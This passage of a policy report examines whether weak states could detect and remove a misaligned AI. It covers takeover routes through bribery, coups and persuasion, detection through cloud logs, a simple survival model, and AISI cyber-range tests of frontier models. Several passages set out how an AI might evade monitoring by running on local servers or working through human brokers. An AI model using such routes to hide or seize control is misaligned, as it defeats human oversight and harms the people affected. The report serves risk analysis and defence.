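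Even if everyone knows that a trading company is running an AI in its compound, nobody may have the undisputed legal authority, physical access and security needed to inspect it or switch it off. The government might have the authority but no police who will go there. The militia that controls the street might have access, but the company pays it for protection. An army that has rebuilt its supply system around an AI could lose the war if it switched the AI off in the middle of an offensive.

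Stopping an AI for good also requires someone who can tell when it has been stopped. In Gruetzemacher's ladder of containment measures, each step stays in force until verification confirms that the threat is gone. He adds that containment may delay the worst outcome without ending the AI's attempts to gain power. Without trustworthy technicians, a government that had shut down its networks to stop an AI would have to guess when to turn them back on. If it did so too early, an AI that had waited out the shutdown could try again.

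Kempkey and colleagues call the loss-of-control argument the most speculative of their three. They rate the likelihood of each step in the other two, but not in this one, because they think numbers would give false precision. They conclude that the subject needs more research. They also concede that satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public information could make war zones easier to observe, in which case the larger concern may be that nobody can intervene. This seems right, since observation can be done remotely but intervention still requires people on the ground.

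Kempkey and colleagues don't raise the objection that disorder also threatens an AI's property. A generator and a satellite dish are worth stealing in a lawless city. The guards may sell them, the landlord may double the rent, or a rival militia may seize the compound. The AI can't sue or call the police. It could pay for better protection, as foreign businesses in war zones do, but this costs money and makes the compound more conspicuous. Disorder in a weak state might therefore deprive an AI of its foothold by accident, though nobody could rely on that as a defence.

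### Arguments about people who misuse AI

Most warnings about AI in poor countries concern people who use it to do harm, such as an insurgent with a powerful model. The model in that case may be doing exactly what the insurgent wants. These warnings apply to a misaligned AI only where the same weakness in the state would help both the AI and a human misuser.

Abungu and colleagues discuss six risks to countries in the Global South. The risks they link to armed conflict and authoritarian rule mainly involve human misuse, and they treat misalignment separately, as a possible cause of mass death. Their evidence about regulators applies to both. In late 2024, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had ever investigated the use of AI in its own society. They blamed a long list of more urgent problems and a shortage of money and expertise, and feared that any intervention would come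 too late. A regulator that can't find out how the secret police use AI is also unlikely to detect an AI that is hiding.

Abungu and colleagues also point out that a government may have no power over the computers that run an AI service. People can get around a block on a foreign service with software that disguises their location. To slow down the service, officials would need to know which data centre runs it, and that data centre is probably in another country.

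Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 countries in the Global South, including India and Brazil, which have far more expertise than South Sudan. The absence of investigations across such a large group is weak evidence about any one country, although the most fragile ones probably haven't done better than the rest. They also cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. If officials in fragile states are equally trusting, they may be slower to suspect a system that seems to help them.

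Some people in rich countries accept that dangerous models will get out, and propose making society more resilient to them through better incident reporting, stronger hospitals and utilities that are harder to hack. The objection is that poor countries can't prepare as quickly, so a release that rich countries could survive might still be disastrous elsewhere. This argument is mostly about criminals and insurgents.

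How far the argument extends to a misaligned AI depends on the defence. Some defences are easy to copy or buy. Airports around the world adopted similar security checks after the attacks of September 2001, and a poor country can install a software update as soon as a rich one has written it. Other defences depend on people, such as engineers who can rebuild a control room or officials whom the public believes. Tools for detecting an AI are mostly easy to copy or buy, while removing one depends mostly on people. A weak state could therefore import some ability to detect an AI long before it could do much to stop it.

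Where hardly anyone knows how to operate a powerful model, few people can misuse one, so low technical skill gives some protection from human attackers. It doesn't protect against a misaligned AI, which doesn't need a skilled user and benefits if nobody nearby understands what it is doing.

Another argument is that AI-enabled coups will come first in countries that use advanced AI without producing it. Developers' safeguards may protect people at home but not abroad, local courts and newspapers may be too weak to object, and a foreign government or company may back a coup to get a mining concession. Guatemala is a loose precedent. In 1954 the United States helped overthrow its government, which had begun to redistribute land from the vast estates of the United Fruit Company, an American firm.

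Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests that the danger is greater in countries that build AI. It considers leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and argues that they could succeed even in an established democracy. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to take part in an ordinary coup, but AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one person. The coups the paper describes require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and a small group is most likely to have exclusive access to such AI in a country that builds it.

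The two predictions may be about different kinds of coup. Taking over a state with a large professional army would require very capable AI, while a few units and a radio station might be enough in a country whose army rarely leaves its barracks. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. AI that could help with the easier kind of coup would presumably exist first.

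Both predictions are about people who want power for themselves, but Forethought describes how such a coup could turn into an AI takeover. The plotters might unknowingly rely on a deceptively misaligned AI, one that hides its real goals, and their coup could succeed for a time before the AI took power from them. In a fragile state, the AI wouldn't need to recruit followers, because it would gain the plotters' control of the palace and whatever army they had. But it would also inherit the state's weakness. Controlling the palace in Juba doesn't bring control of districts that ignore the government, so an AI that wanted the whole country would still have most of the work left to do.

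### What outsiders could detect and what they could remove

South Sudan doesn't have to catch an AI by itself. An AI that can plan well needs powerful computers, most of which are in richer countries, and the companies that run them may notice something wrong before anyone in Juba does.

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cyber security and human rights investigations to find out how well outsiders could spot an AI that had escaped control. The study focused on open-source intelligence, which draws on public information. But the specialists had most confidence in monitoring traffic to inference providers, the companies whose data centres run AI models on request, which is closer to signals intelligence. A few cloud companies run most of the inference for the strongest models. If the AI behind the compound depended on one of those models, each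 step of its reasoning would pass through a data centre, possibly on another continent.

Users can give warnings too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems. Bollinger and colleagues report that it found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims, between October 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders can therefore collect such warnings in bulk without help from developers or governments. This probably works much less well for South Sudan, where few people use these systems and fewer still post their conversations.

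According to Bollinger and colleagues, public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most useful evidence is in private logs held by cloud companies, which are not the organisations now watching for AI risks. Outsiders also see less of an AI as it moves from the cloud to its own machines, and they would see least if it ran entirely on servers inside the compound. But those servers would give it little computing power, so it would have to either think slowly there, unseen, or use a foreign company's computers to think well and risk being noticed.

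Some of the other signs that Bollinger and colleagues recommend watching for depend on a working state. They suggest checking procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings for hints that an institution has drifted under an AI's influence, and they consider this highly feasible. An analyst in London can do this for a British ministry but would have nothing to read for a ministry that publishes no budget, so the method is weakest where local oversight is also weakest.

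Detecting an AI from outside the country helps most when outsiders can also remove it. If the AI depends on a cloud account, the cloud company can close the account without sending anyone to the country or relying on the local police. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI that is confined to data centres as fairly straightforward. It describes an AI that has spread to personal computers as much harder to shut down, and says that finding the machines could be effectively impossible. The claim that weak states are defenseless therefore concerns the AI's own hardware, cash and guards in the country, and the officials who have come to depend on it.

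Outsiders can do little about these. A cloud company can't arrest the broker. A foreign agency may be able to photograph the compound from space, but it needs people in the city to find out which officials take the company's money, and those people need protection afterwards. A foreign air force could destroy the compound, as the United States has carried out air strikes in Somalia for years. But a strike could kill neighbours, would require very good evidence, and would leave the broker free to rent another compound. Foreign governments might also have other priorities, especially if the same AI was threatening their own banks.

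### A small model of both claims

The claim that a country with few networks gives an AI little to seize and the claim that a weak state can't remove an AI fit into one formula. The model is this report's own illustration, and its inputs are invented:

**Chance that a foothold lasts = L × (1 − D × R)**

L is the chance that the AI finds a lever it can use in the country. D is the chance that somebody detects the foothold in time and recognises that an AI is behind it. R is the chance that somebody removes the foothold once they have detected it. D × R is then the chance that a foothold is detected and removed, and 1 − D × R is the chance that it survives.

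| Country | L | D | R | Chance that a foothold lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitized and well defended | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Poorly networked and weak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Newly digitized but still weak | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.56 |

In the digitized and well-defended country, an AI finds a lever 90% of the time. Defenders detect and remove 64% of footholds (0.8 × 0.8), so 36% survive, and the risk is 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.32. In the poorly networked country, the AI finds a lever only 30% of the time, but 94% of footholds survive, so the risk is 0.3 × 0.94, or about 0.28. The third country has bought computers without improving its defences, which doubles L, the chance that the AI finds a lever, to 0.6 and doubles the risk to about 0.56.

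The near tie between the first two countries means little, because a small change in the inputs would reverse their order. The weak state matches the well-defended one when L × 0.94 = 0.324, so the break-even L is about 0.34. The weak state's L is 0.3, and one popular mobile payment system could raise it above the break-even value.

The value of 0.3 for L may also be too low, because it assumes that an AI has trouble using people where there are few computers. If bribery and persuasion work nearly everywhere, L could be 0.9 even in a town without electricity, and a foothold would have about a 0.85 chance of lasting. The claim that low digitization protects fragile states depends heavily on people being harder to use than machines.

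Because the formula multiplies D by R, raising one achieves little while the other stays low. If foreign companies and agencies raised D in the newly digitized country from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance that a foothold lasts would fall from 0.56 to 0.46. Even perfect detection would only lower it to 0.42, still higher than in the digitized and well-defended country. The chance would be 0.50 if only R rose to 0.8, and 0.22 if both D and R did.

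The same arithmetic applies to whether a poor country should install cameras, electronic records and other sensors. Sensors raise D, but they also raise L, because an AI might break into them. In the poorly networked country, where R is 0.3, even perfect detection would leave 70% of footholds in place. If the new equipment raised L from 0.3 to more than about 0.40, the country would be worse off than before, however well the sensors worked. On these numbers, it would do better to pay its police before buying the cameras.

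The model treats each attempt as separate, which probably overstates the weak state's safety. An AI that fails in Estonia may alert the defenders, who will look for it more carefully next time. If it fails in South Sudan because a broker steals the money, perhaps nobody learns anything, and the AI can hire another.

The formula also leaves out how much the territory is worth to the AI. It counts a paid informant in a border town and control of a large data centre as one foothold each. An AI that needs computing power might prefer a 32% chance of keeping a foothold in a rich country to a 56% chance in a country with almost no servers. An AI that only needs somewhere to store a copy of itself and wait would prefer the 56% chance.

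## Country comparisons: digitization, security and reported attacks

Published statistics can be used to partly check the invented inputs of the L, D, R model. They show roughly how many people in fragile states are online, how well governments have prepared for attacks, and how many attacks become public. The attackers in these data are human hackers, and the data are poorest for the countries with the weakest governments.

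### How connected fragile states are

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates internet use every year. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) estimates that 34% of people in the least developed countries are online, compared with 74% worldwide and 94% in high-income countries. "Least developed countries" is a UN category for poor countries that face severe obstacles to development. It includes South Sudan, Somalia, Chad and Myanmar, but not Libya.

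Figures for individual fragile states are much rougher, because war and poverty make household surveys rare. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put South Sudan and Chad between 10% and 20%, Libya at nearly 90%, and Somalia from about 25% to about 50%. "Poorly networked" therefore describes South Sudan but not Libya, which is better connected than the world average.

Even the averages for large groups of countries are uncertain. In 2025, ITU estimated that 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet, but ITU (2026) put the figure at 32%. Growth of 7.4% a year, the rate ITU gave for the least developed countries, would have raised the 23% to only about 25%. Most of the increase probably comes from revised estimates or from changes in which countries count as low-income.

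The share of people online in the least developed countries rose from 4% in 2010 to 18% in 2017, according to Calderaro and Craig's *Transnational Governance of Cybersecurity* (2020). At 7.4% annual growth, the present share would double in about ten years. Price still holds people back, since a basic mobile data package in these countries typically costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual affordability target.

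A national average of internet use also leaves out systems that would matter to an AI. ITU counts people who have gone online in the past year, so its figure doesn't cover the computers of a central bank, a telecom operator or a ministry's payroll office. Yet an attack on any of these could hurt people who have never used the internet. In 2016, when most Bangladeshis were offline, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank, sent payment orders in its name to New York, and stole $81 million.

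If 12% of South Sudanese use the internet, most of them probably live in Juba and a few other towns, and they probably include most of the ministers, bankers, army officers and telecom engineers whom an AI would want to reach. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, so many people who don't use the internet can still take a call from a stranger offering money.

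Armies can also be more digitized than the country around them. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe how both sides in Sudan's war use drones against each other and against civilians. They add that Africa has only about 2% of the world's data centres, so many of the services African ministries use must run on computers abroad.

### How well governments have prepared

Two indices try to measure how ready governments are for cyberattacks. ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index covers nearly every UN member and combines surveys of governments with desk research. Countries earn points for laws, technical bodies such as a CERT, national strategies and agencies, training, and cooperation with others. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian think tank, publishes the National Cyber Security Index, which scores similar factors with a different formula. Calderaro and Craig found a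 correlation of 0.71 between the Estonian index and ITU's 2017 edition (1 would be perfect agreement), so the two appear to measure much the same thing.

On ITU's scale from 0 to 1, the least developed countries averaged between 0.1 and 0.2 in the 2014 and 2017 editions, and developed countries between 0.4 and 0.6. ITU has since published newer editions. The scores mostly measure what a government has set up. A country gets credit for having a computer emergency response team (CERT) even if the team has very few staff, little equipment and only a few hours of electricity a day.

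Calderaro and Craig studied why some countries prepare better than others. They started from the 193 UN members and used regression, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. They tested eleven factors, including income, past cyberattacks, rivalries with other states, civil war, democracy and internet subscriptions, against both editions of the ITU index and the Estonian index.

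The number of scientific and technical articles a country publishes per million people was the only factor that predicted preparedness in all three tests. The average was 1,127 in developed countries and 11 in the least developed. If the two researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, their results imply that a country publishing a hundred times as many articles would score about 0.21 to 0.24 higher on the ITU index, which is more than half of the gap between the two groups. Income had no clear effect of its own. The researchers suggest this is because richer countries produce more knowledge, which then improves their security.

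If they are right, foreign donors can't fix the problem quickly by shipping equipment, because universities take decades to build. But none of the eleven factors measures state capacity. Research needs reliably paid salaries, steady power and a campus safe from shelling, so a country's output of articles may partly reflect how well its government works. The regression can't show whether scientists make a country safer or whether an effective state produces both scientists and security.

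The study's data are also thinnest for the most fragile countries. Missing data cut the sample from 193 countries to 142 for the ITU index and 114 for the Estonian one. Countries at war or without a statistics office are probably overrepresented among those excluded.

In both ITU editions, countries with more severe civil wars scored higher once the other factors were held constant, although the Estonian index showed no such link. Calderaro and Craig suggest that governments facing unrest may pass cyber laws to crack down on dissent. Kenya was not in a civil war, but it offers an example of digital power used against dissent. Tombe and Kilungu recount that during protests over a tax bill in 2024, the government ordered an internet shutdown, while networks of accounts spread pro-government messages with AI-generated pictures. A state that is good at watching its critics may score higher on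 an index without being any better at detecting intruders in government systems such as payroll.

### Hollow digitalization

Niels Nagelhus Schia, of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), uses the term "hollow digitalization" for what happens when networks spread faster than the means to secure them. In *The cyber frontier and digital pitfalls in the Global South* (2018), based on fieldwork in Myanmar, he argues that a company can put up phone masts across a country in a few years, but a government needs much longer to write laws, set standards and train people.

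NUPI's *Poor countries are more vulnerable to cyber attacs* gives pirated software as an example of this vulnerability. People in poor countries often run old or unlicensed operating systems, which may never receive the updates that close known security holes. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked up computers in more than 150 countries in 2017, exploited such a hole. Schia also warns that weak cybercrime laws make countries attractive hiding places for criminals, which bears on whether an AI could use such a country as a base.

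The figures support him only in part. In 2017 the least developed countries' rate of internet use was about a fifth of the rate in developed countries, while their average score on the ITU's cybersecurity index was very roughly a third of the developed countries' score. The two scales aren't really comparable, but if anything the poorest countries' levels were further behind in internet use than in security.

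Comparing changes over time gives Schia's argument more support. Between 2010 and 2017, internet use rose by about 14 percentage points in the least developed countries and 10 in developed ones. Between the 2014 and 2017 editions of the ITU index, preparedness appears to have risen more in developed countries, though some of this may be an artefact because ITU changed its scoring in between. Calderaro and Craig also found that mobile subscriptions had no clear effect on preparedness in any of their three tests, which matters because most people in fragile states connect by phone.

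The e-Governance Academy has published a more direct measure. It takes a country's level of digital development from other indices and subtracts it from the Academy's own security score. A country that scores 60 for digital development and 35 for security would have a difference of −25, which makes it hollow in Schia's sense. A country that scores 12 on both would have a difference of zero and look balanced, although it could hardly defend anything. The measure therefore helps identify countries whose security lags behind their digital development, but it is nearly useless for finding those that are weak in both.

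South Sudan is probably closer to the country with 12 on both. Myanmar in the 2010s is a much better example of hollow digitalization, and Libya is probably another. Both resemble the newly digitized but still weak country in the L, D, R model.

### Few attacks, or few people looking

Vergara Cobos (2024) studied cyber incidents for the World Bank in *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*. She told Active Cyber (2025), a website that interviews security specialists, that systematic global records of incidents did not exist and that most commercial datasets focus on developed countries, so her team used machine learning to build a database of incidents disclosed in the media. According to the World Bank's *Beyond just IT*, she used it alongside records from the University of Maryland, and disclosed incidents worldwide grew by about 21% a year over the past decade. At that rate, the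 count rises nearly sevenfold in ten years.

The World Bank's *From Fiction to Reality* reports that disclosed incidents grew fastest in Latin America and the Caribbean, at 25% a year, and that the region had the lowest average score for protection, 10.2 out of 20. The region digitized rapidly after the pandemic, so hollow digitalization would predict this result. But it also has a lively press, and more reporting would raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Disclosed incidents grew more slowly in Africa, where far fewer people are online. This may be because African networks suffered fewer attacks or because newspapers there heard about fewer of them.

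The same doubt hangs over every count of attacks in a fragile state. An attack enters the records only if somebody notices it, recognises it and tells someone who keeps a list. In many countries a CERT does most of this. Invented numbers show how badly a count can mislead when there is no working CERT:

| Country | Actual attacks | Share recorded | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many networks, working CERT | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
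| Few networks, working CERT | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Many networks, no working CERT | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

Both countries report ten attacks, although the one with few networks is fairly safe and the one without a CERT is in serious trouble. If the second country set up a good CERT, its reported attacks would rise from 10 to 500, and journalists might write about a wave of cybercrime.

This bias may affect the regression too. Calderaro and Craig took their figures on past attacks from a list of publicly known operations, and they warn that some attacks go unreported and that some countries report more than others. In one of their three tests, countries with more known attacks were better prepared. Attacks may prompt governments to prepare, but well-prepared governments would also find more of the attacks against them.

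The best way around the problem is to measure infections from outside, without relying on victims' reports. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, made every infected machine contact certain internet addresses for instructions. Security researchers took over those addresses and logged the machines that connected, so infected computers were counted whether or not their country had a CERT. According to Calderaro and Craig, Asghari and two co-authors found in a 2015 study of the clean-up that infection rates were most closely associated with software piracy and a country's level of digital development. Calderaro and Craig take this as evidence that computers in poorer countries are the most vulnerable, which contradicts Clarke and Knake's view that the most dependent countries have the most to fear.

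The two views can be reconciled because an infection rate is a share of the machines that exist. If a poor country has 100,000 computers and 10% are infected, it has 10,000 infected machines. A rich country with ten million computers and a 1% infection rate has 100,000. The rich country also has more to lose, but an AI that needed only a foothold could use any one of the 10,000 infected machines in the poor country.

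Other data could help to separate safety from blindness:

- Researchers can place decoy computers in a country and count the attempts to break into them. Many attempts alongside few official reports would suggest that real attacks are going unseen.
- Foreign banks and companies keep their own records of fraudulent orders that arrive from a country's networks, whether or not anyone there has noticed.
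- When a country opens a CERT, a sudden rise in reported attacks while outside measurements stay flat would mean that the attacks had been there all along.
- With permission, a friendly team can break into a ministry and time how long it takes anyone to react.

Only the last of these measures detection directly, and it would be the most informative about an AI. It is also the hardest to arrange in a fragile state, because the ministry has to give permission and somebody has to fix whatever the team finds. Outside measurements can't reach networks without an internet connection. Such networks are fairly safe from remote attack, but a bribed employee could still carry in malware on a memory stick.

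### Who gets the strongest defensive AI

In 2026, some defenders gained an AI tool that others lacked. In April the American AI developer Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because it could help attackers. The partners used it to search their own software for security holes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious holes by June, when the company extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

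Anthropic's announcement doesn't list those countries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds Samsung and NATO. None of the named countries is near the fragile end of the scale. A fragile state could be among the unnamed ones, but that is unlikely given how Anthropic chose its partners.

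Anthropic looked for organizations whose software, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe, and it estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. South Sudan, Chad, Somalia and Libya have fewer than 100 million people combined. Partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements, which a ministry with shared passwords and pirated software would fail. The rule is reasonable, because an attacker who broke into such a ministry could use its access to the model, but it means that the organizations with the worst security get help last. Anthropic also plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organizations similar capabilities for specific defensive tasks, but they would need approval too.

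Fragile states may benefit without being members, since many partners maintain software used worldwide. A clinic in Juba could gain more from updates to that software than from direct access to the model, because the clinic has nobody to run the model or check its findings.

The clinic may not install the updates. Anthropic says that most of the effort now goes into checking, disclosing and fixing security holes rather than finding them. Attackers can also use a published fix to work out where the hole was. People who update within a day are safer, but those with pirated copies, or with internet connections too expensive for large downloads, are left with a publicly known hole. Project Glasswing could therefore widen the security gap between countries even as it makes most of the world's software safer. It does nothing for software that a local contractor wrote for a single ministry, unless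 somebody there looks for the holes.

Access can also disappear for political reasons. In 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A weak state that relied on a foreign model for its defence would have had no say in that decision.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Defenders in poor countries could then use such models too, without anyone's permission. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Project Glasswing had reached about 200. In the least developed countries, people who know how to use these tools may be harder to find than the tools themselves.

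## Controlled tests of AI agents against weak defences and against people

Human hackers carried out the attacks in those statistics, and AI agents might do better or worse against the same networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tests how well agents attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. Some of its researchers have also tested how well AI systems persuade people, which matters more where there are few networks to attack.

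### Ranges that nobody defends

AISI builds its cyber ranges with security holes that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. Earlier tests mostly used separate puzzles that each required one skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that such puzzles were too simple and represented defensive monitoring badly.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with roughly twenty computers in four sections, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. The attacker has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how an AI would get in.

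AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had by May, finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the rise from three to six.

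The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs equipment like pumps and turbines. The April version had failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the office computers, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

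AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because neither test range had defenders or defensive software. The tests also didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so it could succeed with an approach that would get it caught in a real company.

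In the L, D, R model, this amounts to setting D, the chance of detection, to zero. The ranges measure how easily an AI can take over a network, but not how long it could keep control. Without defenders, the test is much easier than attacking a real British bank. A ministry in Juba may also have nobody watching its network, so in this respect the test is more realistic for the ministry.

### A range with stronger security

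AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections include encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that automatically guards individual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find.

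The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 12 of 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attacking thirty ministries would cost about $5,000.

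A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, which made the test easier than AISI intended. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features and was using software updates from before September 2026. But it ran the test without internet access, and it thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve the models' results.

AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers. This matters a great deal for a criminal who uses a public service, but less for a misaligned AI running on its own hardware, where no company can filter what it does. Such an AI might be an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but it doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

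Zero Energy still doesn't show how much active defence would change the outcome, because it had automatic protection but no person or AI to investigate an alarm and remove the intruder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

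There is some evidence that AI models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting security holes, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, since the targets were different and the error in Zero Energy gave the models a head start.

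If a foreign donor installed a network like Zero Energy in a ministry in Juba and then left, the ministry would have good settings but nobody to respond to an alarm. The newest models might well take over such a network once they had access. If so, good equipment would do little to make up for the missing staff, and the difference between a strong state and a weak one would depend more on D and R, the chances of detecting and removing an intruder.

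A defensive AI might replace some of the staff, but it would still need people to work with. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government case study from June 2026, describes using AI models to search government software for security holes. The models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and the best results relied heavily on human expertise.

### How a real ministry differs

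AISI's ranges resemble a fragile state's poor defences more than they resemble its equipment. Every computer in a range works, has power, and belongs to a network built for the test. A ministry in Juba might have 15 laptops that aren't on a shared network, and a generator that runs for four hours a day. An attack that needed 15 hours of access would take nearly four days, if the AI could resume where it had left off. If the payroll is on a laptop that never goes online, the AI would need somebody in the office to help.

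Old equipment protects an organisation only if the equipment has no outside connection. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* summarises an NCSC report which warns that energy companies, among others, rely on old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. Such systems may be hard to update or unable to run modern security software. Haigh advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't monitor or update them properly. A waterworks whose pumps have never been connected already follows this advice, but it becomes an easy target if an engineer adds a cheap modem to check the pumps from home.

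The effect of unusual software is harder to judge. An AI that knows thousands of standard products might struggle with an accounting program that a local contractor wrote twenty years ago. But the Astra models solved Zero Energy by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which are also useful against an unfamiliar program. The range contained no old or improvised systems, so it didn't directly test how the models handle them.

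The ranges start inside a network or close to it, so they also leave out the initial break-in, the stage at which a lack of connections should protect a country most. In the NCSC's figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through publicly exposed software, deceptive messages, misused accounts or remote-access services. An office with no online services closes off most of these routes, although a clerk there may still answer a deceptive message on his own phone.

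An AI that breaks into a ministry's computers may not be able to run on them. In 2025, AISI tested models on separate skills that an AI would need to copy itself to other machines, such as obtaining computing power. The best models passed more than 60% of these tests, but AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in copying themselves under real conditions. Models have improved a lot since then, so this judgement may be out of date.

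These results go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. No model could complete The Last Ones until April, and by December models were solving Zero Energy in every completed run. Unusual equipment that confuses an AI now may not protect a country for long.

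### Persuading people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of how well an AI might work through people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, and published their methods before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

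The researchers used six AI models from four developers and several groups of people:

- 132 laypeople whom they recruited online at random
- 87 laypeople who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation
- 43 of the same debaters after about eight more hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place
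- 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising company

| Persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| AI models | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, and they earned £140 an hour for taking part. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

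Both effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation can therefore give an AI influence over people, but little of it lasts. To keep that influence, an AI would have to keep talking to people or give them some other reason to stay loyal. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

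### People an AI would reach by voice or radio

The experiments were done in writing, with adults who were fluent in English and had signed up for online surveys. Most adults in South Sudan can't read, and many speak languages such as Dinka or Nuer, which have given AI models little text to learn from, so the results don't automatically apply to them. The results may apply better to ministers, bankers and senior officers, who can usually read English because it is South Sudan's official language.

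The study does give a reason to expect the AI's advantage to be smaller by phone. The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Much of its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, whether or not they are true.

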